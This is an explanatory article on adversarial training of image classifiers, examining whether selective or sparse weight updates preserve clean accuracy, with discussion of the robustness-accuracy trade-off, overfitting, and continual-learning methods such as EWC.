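# Selective and sparse weight updates in adversarial training: do they preserve accuracy on clean data?

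## Adversarial training and what it means to update only some weights

Adversarial training teaches a neural network to give correct answers even when someone has altered its input to deceive it. The network trains on altered inputs and adjusts its weights (the numbers, often millions of them, that determine its output) until the alterations mostly stop working. This is one of the most reliable defences, but it usually makes the network less accurate on ordinary inputs. Several groups have tried to reduce this loss of accuracy by letting adversarial training change only some of the weights, keeping the rest as ordinary training set them.

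Most of the experiments use image classifiers, and most of those use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as ships, cats and lorries. A classifier takes a photograph and returns a probability for each class. An adversarial example is a photograph altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but enough to make the classifier choose the wrong class. Each pixel has red, green and blue values from 0 to 255, and the attacker can usually raise or lower each value by at most 8, a limit written as 8/255. The attacker may change every pixel at once.

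An ordinary classifier has very little protection against this. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small network on handwritten digits. It classified 99.2% of test images correctly, but only 6.4% after a simple one-step attack (with a looser limit than 8/255, as is usual for digits).

### One training step

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a problem with two nested parts:

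$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and δ for the change to the image. The loss L grows as the network gives the correct label less probability. The condition under the "max" is the per-pixel limit, with ε = 8/255. The inner part looks for the permitted change that raises the loss most, and the outer part looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average.

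Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a large network, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts from a random change within the limit. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives the direction in which to move each pixel value to raise the loss, and moves every value a small fixed amount α in that direction. It then clips anything that has gone past the limit:

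$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L(\theta, x+\delta, y)),\,-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon\big)$$

For CIFAR-10 Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 under a limit of 8. The weights stay fixed throughout the attack.

The training program then holds the altered image fixed and computes the loss again. It takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and moves each weight a small step against its gradient: θ ← θ − η∇L, where η is the learning rate. In full-parameter adversarial training, every weight can change. The program then computes a new attack against the updated network for the next batch of images. Each attack step needs its own gradient computation, so an attack of N steps makes training take roughly N times as long.

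### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the exchange between them

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test images. Robust accuracy is accuracy on test images that a named attack has altered within a fixed limit. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' larger network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Adversarial training gave it 45.8% robust accuracy against PGD-20, a 20-step projected gradient descent attack.

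Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack used. That same network scored 56.1% against a one-step attack and 50.0% against seven-step PGD. Every such figure is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because a better attack might find a harmful change to the input that a weaker one missed.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack to make these bounds tighter. AutoAttack combines two improved versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, an attack that looks for the smallest change that flips the network's answer, and an attack that uses random search instead of gradients. The network fails on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds. Plain PGD can go wrong because its step size is fixed, and because the usual loss becomes almost flat when a network is very confident, which leaves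 the attack with no direction to follow. Of the 49 non-random defences that Croce and Hein tested, 48 were less robust than their papers had reported, 13 of them by more than ten percentage points. One defence with 92.82% clean accuracy had a reported robust accuracy of 66.9%, but only 26.93% under AutoAttack. A method that is said to preserve clean accuracy therefore deserves some suspicion if its robustness has been tested only with PGD.

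Robust models are still less accurate on clean data than ordinarily trained ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models from a public leaderboard with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a closely related design. The robust models averaged 53.44% accuracy under AutoAttack and 87.49% on clean data, 7.59 points below their ordinary counterparts. The most robust model reached 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the average gap in clean accuracy was 17.47 points.

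One can choose how much of this cost to pay. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed a loss called TRADES:

$$L(f(x), y) \;+\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f(x), f(x+\delta))$$

The left-hand term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The right-hand term compares the network's output f before and after the attack and penalises any difference, whether or not the original answer was right. The factor 1/λ controls the weight of this penalty. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on a CIFAR-10 network, clean accuracy fell from 91.31% to 81.72% while robust accuracy rose from 26.53% to 50.64%.

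This setting in the loss provides a useful baseline for judging selective methods. Reducing it from 2 back to 1 raised clean accuracy by 1.8 points and lowered robust accuracy by 3.5 points. A restricted update that gains two clean points and loses four robust ones therefore does no better than changing this setting.

### Overfitting and forgetting

Adversarial training can also go wrong over time, and two of the failures have confusingly similar names.

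Robust overfitting develops slowly during training. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment and tracked accuracy throughout the run. Robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, and fell to 48.6% by the end, even though robustness on the training images kept improving. Clean test accuracy barely changed, from 86.1% to 86.6%. Plain PGD training stopped at the peak was about as robust as the published TRADES result, and none of the standard remedies for overfitting did better on its own than early stopping.

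This matters for selective updates because a network with most of its weights frozen probably has less capacity to overfit. If the full-parameter baseline was trained to the end of its schedule, stopping it early might have removed part of the selective method's apparent advantage.

Catastrophic overfitting happens suddenly, mainly in fast adversarial training, which saves time by replacing PGD with a single large step (the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM). Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named it in *Fast is better than free*, where one run ended with 85.18% clean accuracy and 0.00% accuracy under PGD. Starting the attack from a random change instead of from zero gave 85.32% clean accuracy and 44.01% under PGD. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) showed that this fix fails when the permitted change is larger. They argued that the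 random start helps mainly by making the average change smaller, so that a single straight step better approximates the worst case.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the network every 100 batches to examine the collapse more closely. Between two successive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The single-step attack had stopped producing harmful changes, so the network was in effect training on clean images. Good clean accuracy after adversarial training can therefore be a sign that the training has failed.

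Catastrophic forgetting is the sharp loss of an earlier ability when a network trains on something new. The field of continual learning has developed penalties and averaging schemes to limit it. In adversarial training, the earlier ability would be classifying ordinary photographs and the new task would be withstanding attacks, so forgetting would show up as falling clean accuracy while robustness improves. Catastrophic overfitting shows the opposite pattern, with robustness falling while clean accuracy improves. Researchers dispute whether the usual loss of clean accuracy is forgetting, but the suspicion that it is makes selective updating look promising.

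### Changing some weights and keeping others

A selective update adds one ingredient to the training step. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, write it as

$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^t - \eta\,\big(m \odot \nabla_\theta L_{adv}(\theta^t)\big)$$

The update mask m is a list with one entry, 0 or 1, for every weight, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. If a weight is 0.50, its gradient is 0.2 and the learning rate is 0.1, a mask entry of 1 changes the weight to 0.48, and a mask entry of 0 leaves it at 0.50. A mask of all ones is equivalent to full-parameter training. The attack still runs against the whole network, because the mask affects only the weight update.

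The mask that selects which weights to update can be fixed or recomputed during training. Wang and colleagues choose theirs once, which guarantees that about 95% of the weights keep exactly their original values. Gowda, Zonooz and Arani (2024), in *Conserve-Update-Revise to Cure Generalization and Robustness Trade-off in Adversarial Training*, recompute theirs as training goes on. This gives no such guarantee, because a weight left unchanged at one step may be updated at the next, and by the end few weights may still have their original values.

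Masking individual weights is easy to confuse with three similar techniques. The table shows what each would do to a single 768 by 768 matrix (589,824 weights), a size found in the larger of the image models that Wang and colleagues trained.

| Technique | What training changes | The matrix in the finished network |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing the layer | Nothing in this matrix | Identical to the original |
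| Masking, with 5% trainable | About 29,500 scattered weights | 95% of entries identical to the original |
| LoRA (low-rank adaptation), rank 32 | 49,152 numbers in two small added matrices | The original plus a correction that can alter every entry |
| Pruning | Depends on the method | Some weights removed |

Freezing a layer is the masked step with a zero for every weight in that layer. LoRA instead trains two thin matrices, 768 by 32 and 32 by 768, and adds their product to the original matrix. The original weights remain intact in storage, but the network computes with the sum, so LoRA protects them in a much weaker sense than a mask does. Pruning also uses masks, but a zero in a pruning mask removes the weight instead of leaving it unchanged, as it would in a selective update.

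The hypothesis behind selective updating is that the unchanged weights keep what the network learned from clean data while the changed ones learn robustness. Gowda and colleagues state a version of this hypothesis and look for which weights to hold fixed, to maintain performance on natural images, and which to update on adversarial ones. The hypothesis assumes the network has already been trained on clean data, since random weights contain no learned information to preserve.

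Updating only some weights can still affect the rest of the network. A frozen layer near the output can become less useful because it receives different signals once the layers before it have changed. Many image networks also contain batch normalisation, which rescales signals using running averages that can shift during training even when every weight is frozen. These averages matter a lot. Pan found that a network made by averaging weights over time scored no better than chance until its normalisation averages had been recalculated. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, will also change the "frozen" weights unless the program masks the decay as well as the gradient.

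The direct test is to train the same network twice from the same clean-trained weights, once with the mask and once without, using the same loss, attack, learning-rate schedule and stopping rule. Published baselines often don't meet these conditions. If the selective run starts from a pretrained network and the baseline starts from random weights, or if the selective method also adds a new term to the loss, the difference between them can't be attributed to the mask alone. Both runs need to be evaluated on clean accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy, preferably at several settings of a trade-off parameter like the one in TRADES, to show whether the mask preserves more clean accuracy at the same robustness or only trades one for the other.

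Two further controls would help explain a positive result. A random mask of the same size, which Wang and colleagues include, tests whether it matters *which* weights move. A full-parameter run with a lower learning rate or fewer steps would test the simpler explanation that the network keeps its clean accuracy just because its weights have moved less overall.

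## Is the loss of clean accuracy a form of forgetting?

Adversarial training may lower clean accuracy by overwriting what a network learned from clean images, in which case freezing the right weights should prevent the loss. Another explanation is that attackers exploit some of the features the network learned. A robust classifier has to stop relying on those features, so clean accuracy falls whichever weights are updated. Both explanations can be true of the same network, but freezing weights should prevent only the part of the loss that comes from overwriting.

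### An artificial task in which robustness costs accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, made the second explanation precise with an invented classification task. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

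The first feature is strong, because it matches the label y with probability p, say 0.95. Each of the others is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy, where η is small. One of these weak features is almost useless for predicting the label, but the average of many predicts it well. With d = 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right about 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained only for accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features and mostly ignore the strong one.

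An attacker who can shift every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06 can hardly change the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1. But the attacker can move the average of the weak features from 0.03y to −0.03y, and the classifier that relied on them is then wrong about 99.9% of the time.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can escape this. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy against this attacker is at most

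$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

Out of 1,000 clean inputs, about 50 have a strong feature that points to the wrong label and weak features that point to the right one. An attacker can flip the weak features in the other 950, so that each looks just like one of the 50 with the opposite label. The classifier cannot tell them apart, so its accuracy on the attacked inputs equals its error rate on the 50. At 99% clean accuracy, it makes 10 errors. Even if all 10 fall among the 50, its error rate there is only 20%. It can therefore classify at most 20% of the 950 attacked inputs correctly, which is 190 out of 1,000, or 19%.

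At 96% clean accuracy, the limit on robust accuracy rises to 76%. At 95% clean accuracy, the limit is 95%, which a classifier can reach by using the strong feature alone. Going from 95% to 96% clean accuracy therefore lowers the best achievable robust accuracy by at least 19 points. The theorem covers every possible classifier, so this holds regardless of the training method or which weights are updated.

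### What adversarial training does to the weak features

Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, worked out how a single training step treats strong and weak features. Their theorem concerns a one-layer network with one weight per feature, and a loss of the form g(−y⟨w, x⟩), where g is convex and never decreases. The usual losses for such models have this form. The worst attack shifts each feature by ε in the direction that hurts most given the sign of its weight, which turns the loss into

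$$g\big(\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1 - y\langle w, x\rangle\big)$$

The new term ε‖w‖₁ works like a charge of ε on every unit of weight, and a feature has to be informative enough to pay for it. Chalasani and colleagues measure this by the feature's strength aᵢ, the average value of y·xᵢ after centring the features. For a feature that is independent of the others once the label is known, and whose weight is not zero, the expected update satisfies

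$$\mathrm{sgn}(w_i)\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta w_i] \;\le\; \overline{g'}\,\big(\mathrm{sgn}(w_i)\,a_i - \varepsilon\big)$$

The left-hand side is the distance the weight moves away from zero, and the factor in front of the bracket is the average slope of the loss, which is never negative. If a feature is weaker than ε, the bracket is negative and the feature's weight shrinks on average. The further the feature's strength is below ε, the faster the weight shrinks. In the invented task, ε is 0.06 and each weak feature has a strength of 0.03, so its weight shrinks. The strong feature has a strength of 0.9, so its weight can grow. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that, for a standard linear classifier, this process ends with the weak features having a weight of exactly zero and with clean and robust accuracy both equal to p.

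Suppose an update mask freezes all 10,000 weak-feature weights at their clean-trained values and lets only the strong feature's weight change. If that weight grows only a little, the weak features still determine the prediction and the attacker still controls them, so the network keeps both its clean accuracy and its vulnerability. If it grows enough to outweigh the weak features, the network becomes robust, but its clean accuracy falls to 95% even though 10,000 of its 10,001 weights are unchanged, because freezing weights doesn't guarantee that what they stored will still affect the prediction.

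The theorem describes one average step in a one-layer network, and deep networks are more complicated. In experiments on deep image classifiers, Chalasani and colleagues found that adversarial training made the networks rely on fewer pixels. Penalising large weights directly had much less of this effect, and they concluded that in deep networks the effect need not come from small weights. So one probably can't list the weights in a deep network that belong to weak features, which makes it hard to design a mask that spares only harmless knowledge.

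### Weak features in real photographs

The argument would matter little if photographs contained no such weak features. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether they do by building a training set from altered CIFAR-10 images. For each image, they chose a wrong class, altered the image slightly until an ordinary network predicted that class, and then used that class as the label. A person would see, for example, a cat labelled "dog", and only the slight alteration connected the picture to its label.

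New networks trained on these images were tested on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. They reached 63.3% accuracy when the wrong classes were random and 43.7% when the wrong class followed a fixed rule, such as labelling every cat a dog. Guessing would give 10%. The second result is more striking because the visible content of each picture consistently pointed to the wrong answer, so the alterations must have contained patterns that help to classify clean photographs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) repeated the finding, but also argued that some adversarial examples don't use such patterns. Removing a network's vulnerability to those examples might not reduce its clean accuracy.

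It is hard to say how much of a normal network's accuracy depends on these fragile patterns. A network can learn from them alone, but it wouldn't necessarily lose 43.7 points without them, because robust features carry much of the same information.

### Networks that had nothing to forget

A network can only forget what it learned earlier. Networks adversarially trained from random weights never had a period of clean training, yet they also have lower clean accuracy than ordinary networks. On CIFAR-10, Tsipras and colleagues' ordinary network had 92.20% clean accuracy, while their adversarially trained networks had 89.64% with a perturbation limit (ε) of 2/255, 86.54% with 4/255 and 79.57% with 8/255. Clean accuracy fell steadily as ε increased, as one would expect if a larger ε makes more features too weak to use.

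They also tried something close to the standard remedy for forgetting, which is to keep training on the old kind of data. When half of each batch consisted of clean images, clean accuracy at 8/255 rose from 79.57% to 84.72%, but robust accuracy fell from 41.93% to 37.56%. If forgetting were the only problem, training on clean images should have reduced robust accuracy much less.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) reports another result that is hard to explain as forgetting. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.84% of the clean training images correctly but only 83.51% of the clean test images, compared with 100% and 93.81% for an ordinarily trained network. Nearly all the loss appeared on new images, so it looks like a failure to generalise. A network could in principle forget general patterns while memorising individual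 images, but then a method designed to preserve old answers on old data would not be preserving what the network forgot.

### Where adversarial training does speed up forgetting

The best evidence for the first explanation comes from continual learning, in which a network learns a series of tasks and has limited access to earlier data. In *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner*, Mi, Tang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on the ten CIFAR-10 classes, two at a time. Each network could store 200 earlier images and replay them while it learned new classes. They measured forgetting as how far accuracy on each task fell, on average, from its best level to its level at the end of training.

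Adversarial training raised forgetting on clean images from 60.00 points with ordinary training to 80.58 points, and it lowered final clean accuracy from 48.80% to 28.18%. A larger store of 5,120 images reduced forgetting under both kinds of training, but adversarial training still raised it from 15.35 to 37.72 points.

Mi and colleagues trace this to the way an attack changes the gradient. A network that learned ships earlier and is now learning cats might give a clean cat image a 5% probability of being a ship. An attack on that image raises the probability of wrong answers, perhaps bringing "ship" to 30%. With the usual classification loss, the training step lowers the network's score for "ship" in proportion to that probability, so the effect is six times as strong for the attacked cat. Over many batches of cats, the network learns not to answer "ship". Training on attacked images of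 stored ships raises the score and reduces forgetting, but there are too few to balance the new images.

This is real forgetting, and adversarial training makes it worse, but it depends on the old classes having almost disappeared from the training data. Adversarially training an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on CIFAR-10 keeps every class in full, so in every epoch the ship images counteract any drift towards classifying ships as cats. Only the unaltered versions of the images are missing.

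A control experiment by Mi and colleagues helps separate the effect of adversarial training from that of forgetting. When they trained on all ten classes together, with no sequence of tasks, adversarial training still lowered clean accuracy from 91.81% to 79.33%. That is a loss of 12.5 points, compared with about 21 points in each of the two replay experiments. The comparison is crude because the two effects may not simply add up, but it suggests that more than half of the loss would occur without any forgetting of earlier classes.

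### Adversarial images with the network's own wrong labels

In *AMUN*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2025) found that fine-tuning a clean-trained network on altered images can leave it undamaged, depending on the images' labels. This suggests that the images are not harmful in themselves. The paper is about machine unlearning, which removes the influence of chosen training images from a finished network. For each image to be unlearned, the method searches for a nearby adversarial example, widening the attack's limit until the network's answer changes. It then fine-tunes the network on that altered image, with the network's wrong answer as the label.

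After the method unlearned a tenth of CIFAR-10, test accuracy was 93.45%, compared with 94.33% for a network retrained from scratch without those images. When the method could not use the other nine tenths of the data and fine-tuned the network only on mislabelled adversarial images, test accuracy was still 91.67%.

Pairing each adversarial image with its particular wrong label was essential. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues also tried the original images with the same wrong labels, the adversarial images with different wrong labels, and images randomly altered by the same distance. All three did much more damage, especially without the rest of the training data.

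This happens because the network already predicts the label it is being trained on. If the network classifies an altered cat photo as "dog", training it on that label mainly raises its confidence and moves the boundary between the classes only near that photo. Ordinary adversarial training uses the label "cat", so the network has to reverse its prediction. The unlearning method strengthens the network's association between the fragile dog-like pattern and "dog", whereas adversarial training trains the network to stop relying on that pattern. Ilyas and colleagues showed that such patterns often do indicate the correct class in clean photographs.

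This result shows that a network can update all its weights on adversarial images and forget very little. It doesn't show that a network can become robust without losing clean accuracy, because the method doesn't train it to be robust. Clean accuracy seems to fall mainly because of what the network has to learn to fit the labels.

In the same experiments, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues tested their method with and without a saliency mask, which allows changes only in the weights most relevant to the images being unlearned. The mask raised test accuracy from 91.67% to 91.79% when the method had no access to the remaining data, and lowered it from 93.45% to 93.29% when it did. A mask has little accuracy to preserve when the training target barely conflicts with what the network has already learned.

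### How much of the trade-off is inherent?

Tsipras and colleagues' bound applies to their invented task, and Yang and colleagues argue that photographs do not resemble that task. They measured the distance between CIFAR-10 training images of different classes as the largest difference in any pixel value. On a scale from 0 to 1, even the closest pair was 0.212 apart, almost seven times the usual attack limit of 0.031. They then proved that a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists whenever classes are separated by at least twice the attack limit. This classifier assigns each image to the class with the nearest possible member. The proof does not apply to the invented task, because its classes overlap. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" for image classification.

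This rules out only the simplest claim of impossibility. Two photographs with 3,072 pixel values each will nearly always differ a lot in at least one value, so the separation condition is easy to meet. The classifier in the proof also requires every possible member of each class, while a network is trained on only 50,000 examples.

Lack of data is another possible cause of the loss of clean accuracy, though Tsipras and colleagues' trade-off persists even with unlimited data. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proved the same for simplified transformers that learn each new task from examples in their input. However, *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proved that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. These results are compatible because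 the number of examples needed to approach the best robust classifier doesn't determine how accurate that classifier is on clean images. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) attributes more of the loss to adversarial training itself, which overfits severely in practice and has a matching limitation in theory.

Better algorithms recover some of the loss. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, to the adversarial training method TRADES, and left every weight free to change. Clean accuracy rose from 85.55% to 86.43% and robust accuracy from 46.63% to 49.01%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, *Generalist++* (2025) raised clean accuracy from 64.02% to 65.48% and beat standard adversarial training by 0.92 points under AutoAttack. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial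 and Clean Training* (2025) attributes part of the loss to the difficulty of learning certain features under attack, and improved both kinds of accuracy by redesigning the training labels. The paper on RiFT, a method that retrains one layer after adversarial training, also claims that clean and robust accuracy can rise together.

There may still be a limit on how high clean and robust accuracy can go together. If both can rise, the earlier networks hadn't reached it. But the most robust model in Bunzel's comparison has 93.6% clean accuracy, so the 12-point losses in older experiments were clearly not inevitable.

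*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) describes one reply, Preetum Nakkiran's proposal that accuracy falls because the available classifiers are too simple to be both robust and accurate. If he is right, freezing most of the weights could make accuracy fall further, because it leaves the network fewer ways to become more complex.

### The part a selective update could prevent

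A mask can't keep the accuracy that comes from fragile features while removing the vulnerability they cause. It could preserve robust knowledge, such as a sensitivity to shapes that an attacker can't alter within 8/255. The model may have learned some of this during clean training. Adversarial training may then damage that knowledge on the way to a robust solution, or the model may have trouble relearning it from attacked images. Losing it would be true forgetting, and preventing that loss would not reduce robustness. A mask may also reduce overfitting, but any gain from that would be unrelated to forgetting.

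Networks adversarially trained from random weights have no earlier clean training to forget. This makes them a better reference point for estimating the preventable loss of clean accuracy than the total drop, which combines preventable and unpreventable loss. A selective method that beats such a network on clean accuracy at equal robustness has probably kept some robust knowledge. If it does so only with lower robustness, it has probably kept some of the fragile features too.

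## How continual learning protects what a network already knows

To protect robust knowledge during clean training, a mask has to cover the weights that store it, but those weights aren't labeled. Continual learning faces the same difficulty. When a network learns task A and then task B, training on B changes weights that A relied on. Some remedies limit changes to the weights, and others limit changes to the network's outputs. Selective adversarial training borrows from both kinds of remedy.

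### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced the best-known remedy, elastic weight consolidation (EWC). It leaves every weight free to change, but adds a penalty to the loss that makes some changes more expensive than others:

$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i})^2$$

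L_B is the loss on the new task, θ*_{A,i} is the value of weight i after training on the old task, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The penalty works like a spring that pulls each weight back toward its old value. The spring's stiffness, F_i, is high for weights that mattered to the old task.

The stiffness comes from the Fisher information, which van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, defines for a single weight as

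$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(y|x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y|x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

A weight's score measures how much a small change to that weight would change the network's predictions. For an image from the old task, the calculation finds how quickly the log of each class's probability changes as the weight changes. These rates are squared and averaged using the network's own probabilities for the classes, and the result is then averaged over many images.

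When EWC scores a weight's importance, the order of squaring and averaging gradients matters. If one image gives a gradient of +3 and another gives −3, the average of the squares is 9, but the square of the average is 0. van de Ven found that popular software libraries add up the gradients of a whole batch before squaring them. He split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each and trained a network on them in turn. Average accuracy at the end was 69.53% without EWC, 83.38% with the batched score and 84.91% with the exact score. Computing the exact score on only 500 images still gave 84.57%. A similar choice about when to average arises in methods that rank weights by gradient saliency, such as Gowda and colleagues' CURE.

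The quadratic penalty follows from Bayes' rule. If the data for the two tasks are independent, then

$$\log p(\theta \mid D_A, D_B) = \log p(D_B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_A) - \log p(D_B)$$

The term log p(D_B | θ) is the loss on task B with its sign reversed. The term p(θ | D_A) describes how plausible each setting of the weights is after training on task A. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, so EWC approximates it with a bell curve for each weight, centred on the old value with variance 1/F_i. The log of this curve is −½F_i(θ_i − θ*_{A,i})² plus a constant, which gives the penalty. Researchers then add the factor λ and tune it by experiment.

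In adversarial training, task B consists of altered copies of task A's images, and the alterations change whenever the network's weights do. The derivation of elastic weight consolidation (EWC) assumes that the two tasks' data are independent, which they are not here, so it only loosely justifies using EWC in adversarial training.

### An example with two weights

Suppose a network has two weights, both at 0 after the old task, with importance scores F of 100 and 1. The old-task loss is ½(100θ₁² + θ₂²). The new task adds a loss of ½(θ − 1)² for each weight, which is lowest at θ = 1. With λ = 1, EWC minimises the sum of these losses by setting each weight to 1/(1 + F), which is about 0.01 for the important weight and 0.5 for the unimportant one. The table compares EWC with other ways of protecting the old task.

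| Method | Important weight | Unimportant weight | Old-task loss | New-task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 1 | 1 | 50.5 | 0 |
| EWC, λ = 1 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| Same penalty on both weights | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.90 |
| Freeze the important weight | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Freeze the unimportant weight | 1 | 0 | 50 | 0.5 |

Each mask freezes one of the two weights, and the network learns the new task equally well with either mask. But the loss on the old task is a hundred times higher when the mask freezes the wrong weight. Which weights are frozen therefore matters much more than how many, and a paper that reports only the percentage of weights its method leaves unchanged omits this information.

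Freezing the important weight is still slightly suboptimal, because it allows no change to that weight and puts no limit on the other. EWC with λ = 0.3 has a lower loss on both tasks, 0.35 on the old one and 0.49 on the new one.

The equal penalty in the table is strong enough to match EWC on the old task, but it leaves the new task mostly unlearned. Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same thing in a real network trained on a series of handwritten-digit tasks, each with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. With plain training, the network forgot the old tasks. An equal penalty on all weights reduced the forgetting but stopped the network from learning the new task properly. With EWC, the network forgot less and still learned the new task.

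### Where the importance scores go wrong

The full Fisher information matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, so it is far too large to store for a modern network. EWC keeps only the diagonal, which has one score per weight, and ignores interactions between weights.

Suppose the old-task loss is ½ · 100(θ₁ − θ₂)², so that only the difference between the weights matters. Both weights have a diagonal score of 100. Moving both from 0 to 1 would leave the old-task loss unchanged, but EWC with λ = 1 would hold both near 0.01. Moving one to 1 and the other to −1 would raise the old-task loss to 200, but the penalty would be only 100. A diagonal penalty can therefore block harmless changes and underestimate the damage from harmful ones.

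Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the scores by adding random noise to the weights of a network trained to play the video game Breakout. Performance suffered less when the noise was concentrated on weights with low scores than when it was spread evenly, so the scores are informative. But when the noise went only into weights that the scores rated as having no effect, performance suffered just as much as when it was concentrated on low-scoring weights in general. They concluded that the method is overconfident about which weights are unimportant. This is a concern for mask design, because a mask lets the supposedly unimportant weights change without restriction.

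*An efficient forgetting-aware fine-tuning framework for pretrained universal machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2025) reports more encouraging results from a similar experiment on a materials science model that predicts the forces between atoms. Accuracy on the original data began to fall quickly at a noise level of 0.01 when the noise was added without using the Fisher scores, but stayed stable up to about 0.1 when the scores guided the noise.

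EWC has a further problem in adversarial training that more accurate calculation wouldn't solve. The Fisher score measures how much a weight affects predictions on clean images. A weight that detects a fragile pattern can affect those predictions as much as one that detects a shape, so EWC would protect both and preserve some of the network's vulnerability.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues also rely on large networks having many equally good weight settings, which makes it likely that a good solution for the new task lies close to the old one. This is plausible for two sets of digits but much less certain for clean accuracy and robustness, because the best solutions for each may use different features.

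### Masks, old answers and old data

A hard mask is the limiting case of EWC in which some weights are fixed and the rest are unconstrained. HAT, a continual learning method, learns such a mask over the parameters that matter for each task. Ebrahimi et al. (2020), in *Adversarial Continual Learning*, note that methods that divide up a fixed network this way can often handle only a limited number of tasks before capacity runs out. (The "adversarial" in their title refers to a training technique, not to attacks on inputs.) Adversarial training needs room for only two tasks, so this limit should matter less.

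Another approach ignores the weights and protects the network's answers. In *Learning without Forgetting*, Li and Hoiem (2016) train on data from the new task alone and use the old network's outputs to preserve its abilities. In simplified form, the loss is

$$L_B(\theta) + \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(f_{old}(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x)\big)$$

where D_KL measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. If the old network gave an image a 90% probability of being a cat and 8% of being a dog, the new network pays a penalty for departing from those figures. The weights can move as far as they like, provided the answers stay put. In the example where only the difference between two weights matters, output matching would allow both to move to 1, which EWC would prevent.

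Output matching compares the current network's answers with those of a fixed earlier network, so it resists drift. TRADES has a similar-looking term, but it compares the current network's answers on an image before and after an attack, and both can drift together away from what the original network would have given. If the reference network for output matching is undefended, the inputs have to be chosen with some care, because its answers are good targets on clean images but wrong on images that fool it.

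In *Towards Continual Task Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, McCaffary (2021) objects that output matching takes longer to train with each added task and can produce poor solutions for new tasks. In *In Defense of the Learning Without Forgetting for Task Incremental Learning*, Oren and Wolf (2021) dispute the usual view that output matching works for two tasks but fails on long sequences of tasks. They report that with a suitable architecture and standard image augmentation, it beat the newer methods of the time.

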